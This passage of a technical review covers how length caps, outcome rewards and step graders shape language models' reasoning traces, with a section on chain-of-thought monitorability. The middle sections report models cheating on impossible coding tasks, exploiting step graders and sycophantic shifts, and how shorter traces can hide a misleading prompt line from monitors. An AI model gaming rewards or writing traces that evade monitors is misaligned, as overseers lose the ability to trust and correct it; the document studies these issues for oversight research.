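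The effect also appears without reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on its own correct traces of up to 4k tokens. When they used traces that had ended naturally, the model scored 83.0% at 64k. When they cut longer traces at 4,096 tokens and kept those with a correct forced answer, it scored only 40.4%. According to the researchers, the two sets differ only in whether the reasoning ends naturally. But the longer traces probably came from harder problems, so the training problems may differ too.

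Another experiment suggests that cut-off reasoning makes bad training material. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model learned to operate websites from a teacher's examples. It completed 41.5% of test tasks after training on examples with the teacher's full reasoning, 33.6% with the reasoning removed, and 26.8% with each passage of reasoning cut to 250 characters.

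### Making the trained model continue

Zavidnyi and colleagues tested whether the model trained with the 4k cap was only stopping too early. They removed the closing marker and the answer from its responses, added "Wait", and let it continue, up to four times per response, with room for 64k tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on AIME and rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. In one AIME example, the model had already found the right answer, 25, and used the extra text to confirm it. The researchers conclude that the training compressed the reasoning itself and didn't just move the stopping point.

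That may be right, but this is a weak test of it. The continuations added only about 2,600 tokens to traces of about 5,000, which left them far short of the 27,000 tokens that the original model uses. "Wait" also did little for some models in Wu's experiments, which didn't involve training caps. The result shows that "Wait" doesn't restore the lost accuracy, but another method might.

The researchers suggest that stating the budget in the prompt during training might prevent the loss, because the model could then link short thinking to the statement. But in one of their own tests, a model trained with a 4k cap and a prompt that always stated it scored 52.2% at 64k when they left the statement out, against 76.1% for the original model. That model had trained with only one budget, however, so nothing in its training required it to use the number. Training with many budgets, as Reflection did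 for Beam, might work better.

### Training with more room than the task seems to need

A short cap on reasoning during training can also hurt a model on problems unlike those it trained on. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to find roots of polynomials, with caps from 128 to 4,096 tokens. On new polynomial problems, accuracy peaked at a cap of 256 and then fell slightly. On arithmetic expressions, which were absent from the training data, accuracy kept rising through the largest cap. The pattern was the same when every model had 4,096 tokens in the test, so the difference came from the training.

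One of their examples shows what models learned under the short caps. The task is to find the smallest root of $5x^3 + 13x^2 + 4x - 4$ as a fraction $n/m$, and then give $|n| \cdot |m|$. The roots are −2, −1 and 2/5, so the answer is 2. The model trained with a 128-token cap wrote only the answer. The one trained with a 256-token cap claimed that the roots were −4, −2 and 1/2, called −2 the smallest, and also answered 2. The one trained with a 4,096-token cap tried candidates until −2 worked, then factored the polynomial to find the other roots. All three answers would earn the full reward, but only the last method is much use on other problems.

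Xue and colleagues also prove, for simplified models, that extra steps can rule out wrong solutions that fit the training data. Here is a small case of one of their theorems. The right rule sends 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 0, and the training data leaves out what happens to 2. A model that applies a rule once can fit the data and still send 2 anywhere. Now suppose the model has to get its result by applying some rule four times in a row:

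- It can send 2 to 0, because going round the cycle four times has the same effect as going round it once.
- It can't send 2 to 1. That would make 1 and 2 swap places, and any swap cancels out after four rounds.
- It can't leave 2 where it is, because after four rounds 0 would have ended up at 2 as well, instead of at 1.

In the proof, which concerns one fixed rule applied repeatedly, only the right rule is left. A reasoning trace doesn't work that way, so the proof shows how longer computation could help, but not that it does so in language models. Xue and colleagues don't claim the benefit is universal, and their language-model experiment covers one small model and two kinds of problem.

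The JetBrains results fit the idea, though. Raising the cap from 4k to 8k improved Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy at 64k by 5.6 points on AIME, 6.9 on GPQA and 8.0 on LiveCodeBench. The model had trained only on mathematics, so the larger cap helped at least as much on kinds of problem it hadn't trained on.

### What readers learn from longer traces

Shorter traces may also reveal less about how a model behaves. In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, described how OpenAI measures this. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict some property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes. They used three kinds of test:

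- They add something to the prompt, such as a hint at one of the options, and the monitor has to detect whether it influenced the answer.
- They pick mathematics and physics problems for which every known solution uses one of a few theorems. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for one of those solutions in the trace.
- They set up situations in which the outcome gives the behaviour away. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to find signs of that.

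The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of other cases in which it raises no alarm. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and raises no alarm in 95% of the others scores 0.76. Tossing a coin scores 0.25, and always raising the alarm scores 0.

The hint tests need an adjustment because a model might have chosen the hinted option without the hint. Suppose it picks that option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers therefore gets the maximum score for detection.

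Higher effort settings produced longer traces, and monitorability generally rose with them. The same models took the same tests at each setting, so harder questions can't explain the trend. A monitor that read only the trace also did much better than one that read only the model's actions and answers.

Factors other than trace length also affect the scores. Among the models tested, o3-mini had some of the highest scores for its trace length, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest scores. All the monitors were OpenAI models, and the traces of other OpenAI models may have been easier for them to interpret. Scores were also very low on one test of whether a model changes its judgment of a personal conflict to please the user.

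### A smaller model that thinks longer

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it may need to write down less of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares models that span a hundredfold range of pretraining computation. A smaller model at high effort could roughly match a larger one at low effort on mathematics, science and coding, and it was easier to monitor. But the smaller model used more computation for each answer and was slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The comparison leaves out waiting time, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend.

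Another option is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, and let the monitor read the new trace. In early tests this improved monitorability, especially at low effort, and the new trace helped more than the model's reply. This requires extra computation only when someone asks a follow-up question.

### Do length penalties hide information?

A low effort setting and a length penalty both shorten traces, but a penalty could also teach a model to leave out the parts that readers need. There is little evidence on whether this happens. In one of the few direct tests, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using a hard cap, L1's stated targets, or Moonshot's comparison with other rollouts.

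In one test, the prompt included information about the user's views. Monitorability fell by no more than 0.08, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. The short traces still described the user and related the answer to the user's views.

Another test added a misleading line to medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered them by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B. Some traces no longer mentioned the misleading line. Others mentioned it only as agreeing with a medical argument, which made the line look harmless.

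The drop at 512 tokens may come from the short traces rather than the penalty. L1 uses the same trained weights at every target, and on Qwen3-4B it lost little with a target of 3,000 tokens. A user who wants a more informative trace from such a model may only need to ask for a longer one.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether reading a trace helps another model predict answers to similar questions. Training made the traces less useful in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently. Before L1 training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and for 1% of the others. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it also predicted diabetes in about half of its answers for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still presented glucose as the main factor. By contrast,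 Moonshot's method shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and made them slightly more useful for prediction.

Other results are mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in toy tasks. A post on the forum LessWrong, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, reports that Qwen3-4B took more shortcuts after training with a length penalty but showed no critically bad side effects. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test agents acting over many steps, where oversight is a growing concern.

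## Does rewarding right answers produce sound reasoning?

RLVR checks only the final answer, so it can improve the reasoning only indirectly. Researchers disagree about how well this works, partly because they measure different things. Some test whether the steps are correct, while others test whether the model uses them or whether a reader can follow them.

### Why sound traces should win

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards do favour good reasoning. They call a trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's rollouts have correct traces. A correct trace leads to the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and a flawed one with probability $\beta$. With many rollouts per problem, the average GRPO advantages are

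$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p = 0.4$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the average reward is 0.54 and $\sigma$ is about 0.5. Correct traces then get an average advantage of +0.72 and flawed ones −0.48, so training makes correct traces more probable.

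The proof assumes that the group of rollouts is large and contains both right and wrong answers. It also assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, but $\beta$ is an average over every kind of flawed trace. Suppose a quarter of the flawed traces use a memorised answer and are right 90% of the time, while the others are right 10% of the time. The average is still 0.3, but the traces with the memorised answer get an advantage of +0.72, the same as the correct traces. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed habits that happen to give right answers, and that the theorem covers only the training problems.

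To test their view, they had to account for the finding that a base model, given enough attempts, often matches or beats the same model after RLVR. The measure used is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts at a problem gives the right answer. Yue and colleagues (2025) had concluded that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already reach.

Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's right answers came from bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if a judge model also approves the trace. If $G$ attempts include $C$ right answers, and $D$ of those have approved traces, then

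$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

With eight attempts, three right answers and one approved trace, Pass@4 is 93% and CoT-Pass@4 is 50%.

On Pass@K, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with and sometimes overtook a version trained with the DAPO recipe. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every $K$ up to 1,024. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks and absent on one with many physics problems.

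The measure is meant to exclude solutions like one the base model gave to a problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin. The model assumed the rhombus was a square and put the crossing point on the curve, but still got the correct answer, 480.

In the researchers' own DAPO run, the share of correct answers with approved reasoning traces rose slowly from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

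The dispute over Pass@K isn't settled. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that training can commit a model to a wrong approach before it has sampled a rare right one. The model then does better on its first attempt but solves fewer problems when given many attempts.

### What a judge model misses

Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter judge distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with three judgments per trace, and checked some of its verdicts by hand. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this judge and two larger ones on traces with planted errors. They took 720 solutions with right answers and edited each in several ways. These are the percentages that a majority of each judge's verdicts accepted:

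| Version of the solution | Wen's judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number in the middle changed | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Only the final answer changed | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| The same wrong answer throughout | 62 | 54 | 25 |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a trace. The researchers didn't check by hand whether later steps used those numbers, so some may have been in side remarks. The last two rows show a clearer failure. The two larger judges accepted a wrong answer more often when the trace agreed with it, so they seem to have checked mainly whether the trace and the answer matched. Wen's judge accepted most wrong answers whether or not the trace agreed with them.

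Approval by these judges is therefore weak evidence that the steps are correct. It still provides some information, because Qwen3.6 approved 62% of the right answers from the older Qwen2.5 models and 95% of those from newer models. Hand checks by Wen and colleagues also found errors in the base model's work. But CoT-Pass@K now adds little to Pass@K. With 64 attempts per problem, Pass@K was higher by an average of 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for the newer ones, the largest of which had 9 billion parameters.

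Programs can judge traces more reliably when the problems are designed for automatic checking. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial word problems in which each quantity depends on known others, so a program can check whether every step uses the right ones. They trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, to imitate flawless traces. On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always came with valid traces. But 31.6% of right answers had invalid traces on the hardest problems, which needed 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in training. More than half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities in a step. Luck explains some of the right answers with invalid traces, because always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

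That model learned by imitation alone. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) also applied GRPO and found that it raised accuracy but did not consistently make traces more valid. In some cases, validity fell while accuracy rose. Right answers and valid traces were only weakly related in these experiments. The argument for outcome rewards depends on the assumption that $\alpha$ is clearly greater than $\beta$, and this weak relation undermines it.

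### Traces the model doesn't need

Yu and colleagues, at Stanford, tested whether RLVR makes a model depend on its trace and whether it makes the trace clear enough for someone else to use. To measure causal importance, they cut a trace of $T$ tokens after every token $k$ and record the probability $p_k$ that the model gives to its eventual answer. They compare each $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace:

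$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here each distribution has two outcomes, "this answer" and "any other". With base-2 logarithms, JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones.

Here are two invented traces for 17 × 24, cut at only four points to keep the sum short:

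| Share of the trace kept | Trace A: probability of 408 | JS | Trace B: probability of 408 | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.003 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.000 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.38 | | 0.002 |

In trace A the model works towards the answer, while in trace B it had practically settled on 408 before it began.

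The score also depends on where in the trace the model makes progress. A model that gets from 0.05 to 0.95 in the first tenth of its trace and spends the rest on checks scores only about 0.07, even though it needed that first tenth. A low score can therefore mean overthinking as well as decorative reasoning.

For sufficiency, the researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini. If $a_1$ is its answer when it also sees the question, and $a_2$ its answer when it doesn't, then

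$$\text{sufficiency} = \mathbf{1}[a_1 = a_2]$$

which means 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. Given "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, add them", it should reach 408 either way, for a score of 1. Given "split the second number, multiply, add", it needs the question, so the score is 0. A trace with the error 17 × 4 = 58 can also score 1, because the second model would follow it to 398 both times. Neither measure tests whether the steps are correct.

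Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles with programs that score the answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Traces that started clear and important tended to stay so, while those that started near zero rarely improved. On a small sudoku, the trained model's trace only restated the rules. A Llama model's trace for another number puzzle ended up as "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

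Both measures reliably improved only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

A likely explanation is that the model could learn many of these puzzles without written reasoning. The researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained without written reasoning did about five points better on average. On the other tasks, the model trained with it did 18 points better.

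Switching the algorithm to Dr. GRPO didn't help on the five tasks tested, but moving to a harder subject did. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

The researchers give a sample from that run as an example of clearer reasoning, but its reasoning is wrong. The problem asks for the area between $y = |x|$ and $y = 3 - |x|$. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. That triangle also has an area of 4.5, so the model got full marks.

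### Making the model use its trace

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a little imitation before reinforcement learning. They took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and asked o3-mini, a stronger model, for worked solutions. Then they fine-tuned the model on the traces without the final answers and ran RLVR as before. These are approximate values at the end:

| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
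|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. Even two or eight examples were enough to stop the traces from collapsing, which suggests that the model had lacked a usable way of writing down its work, and that outcome rewards could build on one once the examples supplied it.

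The second remedy needs no examples and adds causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward, with the same weight as the answer. Rewarding either one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into the trace, so the researchers also scored sufficiency after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained.

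But a trace can score well on these measures and still be nonsense. In one sample, a model trained for causal importance was asked how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It invented two lists of three-digit numbers and answered 557. The extra rewards encourage a model to write down steps and depend on them, but they can't supply a method the model lacks.

### Right answers from wrong solutions

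Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked directly at whether solutions are correct. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward, and four annotators with advanced mathematical training read its solutions to about 165 problems, four for each. Their table of right answers with flawed reasoning has six categories:

| Flaw | Cases | Example |
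|---|---|---|
| Missing check | 34 | Divides by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$ |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Generalising from a few cases | 21 | Tests $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then declares a rule for every $n$ |
| Miracle step | 21 | Derives $x = -827$, then continues with the correct $x = 73$ |
| Unproven assumption | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the right case |
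| Harmless error | 15 | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value |

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. A student would lose a mark or two for a missing check, while a miracle step means that the written derivation didn't produce the answer at all.

To find out where such answers come from, the researchers made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the benchmark, the right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems. It was among them for 83% of problems where the solution had miracle steps, and 63% of problems where the solution had other flaws. The researchers think the model memorised many of these answers in pretraining. The evidence is only a correlation, but guessing seems unlikely to explain answers such as $2^{1009}$.

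Larger models make such errors too. The researchers picked 32 problems on which their small model had reached right answers only by flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Annotators found flawed reasoning in 4 of the 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The researchers chose the problems to provoke these failures, so the rates would be lower on ordinary problems. The o4-mini solutions skipped many steps, which made them hard to assess.

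### Rewarding the solution as well as the answer

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a mark for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Each rubric had to work for any valid method, and gave points for stating a strategy, verifying each property the strategy needs, and connecting the steps to the conclusion. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to give the same marks as Gemini. The reward for a rollout was its mark divided by ten.

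The grader gave full marks to some flawed solutions: 17.6% of the right answers with full marks had flawed reasoning. It still detected flawed solutions better than a general step grader, and better than a model of similar size that had only a list of the six flaws.

With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one right answer and a solution that Gemini approved rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote longer solutions with more chances for mistakes.

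Gemini wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which could have favoured the rubric-trained model. The human check found no sign of this. Gemini wrongly rejected about one in six sound solutions from each model and accepted few flawed ones.

The same check shows a smaller improvement, though. The annotators judged that the outcome-trained model produced 251 sound solutions and 152 flawed ones with right answers, while the rubric-trained model produced 304 and 153. So the flawed share of right answers fell only from 38% to 33%, and much of the benefit came from solving more problems properly. The rubric-trained model also had indirect help from Gemini, a much stronger model, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of that help from the effect of the rubrics.

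*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also found a benefit from rewarding the steps. Among its small models, a reward based 90% on the steps and 10% on the answer gave the highest score for valid traces, but that score was only 0.60.

### When the answer depends on the steps

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider whether the model can do a task without writing out steps. If it can get better at a puzzle by improving its immediate guess, an outcome reward will reinforce the better guess and whatever text comes before it. If it needs the steps, rollouts with useless steps will mostly fail. This fits the findings of Yu and colleagues, who saw traces improve on hard mathematics and on the tasks with the largest gains, and of Wen and colleagues, whose clearest evidence for better reasoning came from AIME.

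Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, built a task that forces the issue. Four letters sit in four boxes, and the model has to track them through a series of swaps, writing out all the boxes after each one. Xin replaced one of these written states with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the model relies on its trace, its answer should follow from the planted error. These are the shares of answers that did, for Qwen3 models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant:

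| Parameters | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 97% | 100% |

Without written steps, every model that could do the task at all did no better than guessing once a problem had four or more swaps. Larger models relied on their steps more, mostly because they were better at tracking the boxes. Size still mattered when Xin counted only problems where the model's steps had been correct up to that point. Post-training made a large difference only at 1.7 billion parameters, where it also made the model far more accurate. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, but it gives no sign that post-training by itself makes a capable model rely on its steps.

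A model can also rely on its steps without reasoning soundly. When an error was planted in those steps, the largest models followed it to a wrong answer almost every time, and no model corrected it in more than 6% of cases.

Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how necessary a model's reasoning steps were to its answers in mathematics. DeepSeek's general model V3.2 scored 4% and R1-32B 91%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 9% and o4-mini 88%. The study attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, but the Grok and Gemini models it tested didn't fit the pattern. R1-32B is presumably the model DeepSeek distilled from R1, in which case it learned to reason by imitating R1. The study also compared different models rather than one model before and after training.

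The controlled training experiments all used small models. Yu and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, and Mang and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion. Even the 32-billion-parameter model that Wen and colleagues tested is small next to today's leading systems. A larger model may rely more on its written steps when a task requires them, but it can also do more tasks without them. In Xin's experiment, the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model solved 9% of two-swap problems without written steps, and the largest solved 58%.

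## How can a learned judge grade the steps during training?

An outcome reward can reinforce unsound steps, so one remedy is to grade the steps as well. A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. Training it requires many example steps labelled right or wrong.

### Labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first wrong one. To get the most from each label, the researchers mainly picked solutions that their current grader rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

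The grader's score for a solution is the product of the probabilities that each step is right. Steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 give a score of 0.28. The product also shrinks as solutions get longer, so a solution with twenty steps, each rated 0.97, scores only 0.54 even though no single step looks doubtful.

The researchers used the grader to choose among many solutions to the same problem. Its choices were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On a separate set of recent exam and competition questions, with 100 solutions to choose from, its choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

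Lightman and colleagues left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. Their results show that a step grader can pick out good solutions, but not that its scores can be used to train a model to write them.

### Labels from finished attempts

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) computes a label for each step automatically. It defines a good step as one that can lead to the right answer. To test a step, a second model, the completer, finishes the solution $N$ times from that point, and a program checks the answers. The soft label is the share of completions that end in the right answer. The hard label is 1 if any completion does, and 0 otherwise.

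Here is an invented estimate for a flawed solution to 17 × 24, with eight completions per step:

| Step | Completions that reach 408 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 17 × 4 = 58 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

The second step is wrong, but two completions corrected the mistake, so the step gets a hard label of 1, meaning good. More completions make this error more likely. If each has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, at least one of four will recover 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. The opposite error happens on hard problems. If the completer succeeds from a sound step only 5% of the time, all four completions will fail 81% of the time, giving the sound step a label of 0.

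On 160 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, hard labels from four completions were right 86% of the time, and accuracy fell as they added completions. That test used easy problems and a completer with 70 billion parameters. The training labels came from a completer a tenth of that size, so they may have been less accurate.

Wang and colleagues then used the step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when a learned grader scored only the whole solution. This doesn't show that step scores beat RLVR, because neither version used an exact check of the answer as its reward. The trained model also seems to have become too good for the grader to judge well. When the grader chose among 256 of the trained model's solutions, its choice was correct 41.1% of the time, while the most common answer was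 correct 42.3% of the time.

Later methods get their labels from other sources. *ScalePRM* (2025) relies on repeated checks by a model instead of human labels or known answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step graders

DeepSeek-AI tried process reward models while developing R1 and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And models learn to exploit such graders, so developers have to retrain the graders, which takes extra resources. DeepSeek-AI still found them good at ranking finished answers, but judged that their benefit in large training runs didn't justify the computation. It added that its failure didn't prove the approach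 unworkable.

More recent designs limit the damage by leaving the check of the final answer in charge.

### Grading steps only when every answer is wrong

GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, and such groups are common. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one training set and 82.9% in a harder one. A full pass of GRPO training lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

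VeriGate uses step scores only in these groups. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training follows the ordinary GRPO formula and ignores the step grader. If all the answers are right, it also ignores the grader, because the model has already solved the problem. If all are wrong, each step $j$ of rollout $i$ receives the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps in that rollout:

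$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the grader's score for step $k$, $S_i$ is the number of steps in the rollout, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the sums in the group. Every token in a step gets that step's advantage. Take two invented rollouts that both end in a wrong answer:

| Rollout | Step scores | Sums | Advantages |
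|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 | +1.70, +0.27, −1.01 |
| B | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.3, 0.1 | +0.74, −0.69, −1.01 |

Both rollouts start with an equally good step, but A's gets more credit because a good second step followed it.

Summing the scores could, though, encourage a model to write more steps. If scores run from 0 to 1, ten mediocre steps rated 0.3 add up to 3.0, while three good steps rated 0.9 add up to 2.7. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling all the sums for a problem leaves the advantages unchanged, which blocks one way of exploiting the grader. The proof doesn't cover adding steps to a single rollout, because that changes only that rollout's sum.

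The researchers report gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for one with 7 billion. These are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, average accuracy over six mathematics test sets rose by 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the smaller model's gain came from AMC, where its score went from 15.1% to 27.7%. These are the six-test averages for the smaller model, worked out from the published scores:

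| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores only when all answers are wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's sums on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Restricting when the grader's scores count matters much more than how they enter the formula. Even a crude product of step scores comes within about a point of VeriGate with the restriction, but if the scores always count, the product ruins the model, which learns to raise its step scores without solving more problems.

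### Lower rewards for flawed right answers

VeriGate ignores the grader whenever some answers are right and others wrong, so it does nothing about right answers that rest on bad steps. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *FAPO*. Using Qwen3-32B as the judge, they found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the right answers from three models. In an ordinary training run, accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share stayed at about 30%.

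Their rule gives a sound right answer 1, a flawed right answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. GRPO then compares the rollouts in a group as usual. Suppose a group of eight contains three flawed right answers, and the other five change as the model improves:

| Group of eight | Sound | Flawed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: 1 sound, 3 flawed, 4 wrong | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 |
| Late: 4 sound, 3 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |

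Early in training, a right answer with flawed reasoning scores above its group's average, so training reinforces it. Once sound answers outnumber wrong ones, the same flawed answer scores below the average, and training discourages it. This switch happens separately for each problem, without a schedule. Ding and colleagues wanted the switch because flawed answers seem useful early in training. In an early trial that treated them as wrong from the start, the model ended up better than with ordinary rewards but improved more slowly at first.

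Calling Qwen3-32B for every rollout would be too slow, so the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on its labels. The judge is given the known answer and must name the first paragraph with an error. Its reward is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. On flawed solutions, the reward also falls as the guess gets further from the labelled error. For example, if the error is in paragraph 3 of 10 and the judge names paragraph 5, the reward is 0.8. A lucky verdict of "flawed" therefore earns less than finding the flaw. On a test set of solutions with right answers, 87.5% of those the judge flagged were really flawed, and it caught 91.4% of the flawed ones.

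For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, ordinary reward | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Average accuracy over six tests, including a programming test, rose from 51.0% to 54.8%, and training took less than 20% longer. Qwen3-32B measured the shares of flawed answers, and its labels also trained the judge, so those shares may make the method look better than it is. People also read 20 right answers per test from each model, and the number they found flawed fell from 4 to 2 on AIME 2024, from 1 to 0 on AIME 2025, and from 10 to 7 on GPQA. GPQA's four options make lucky guesses easy, and FAPO removed few of them.

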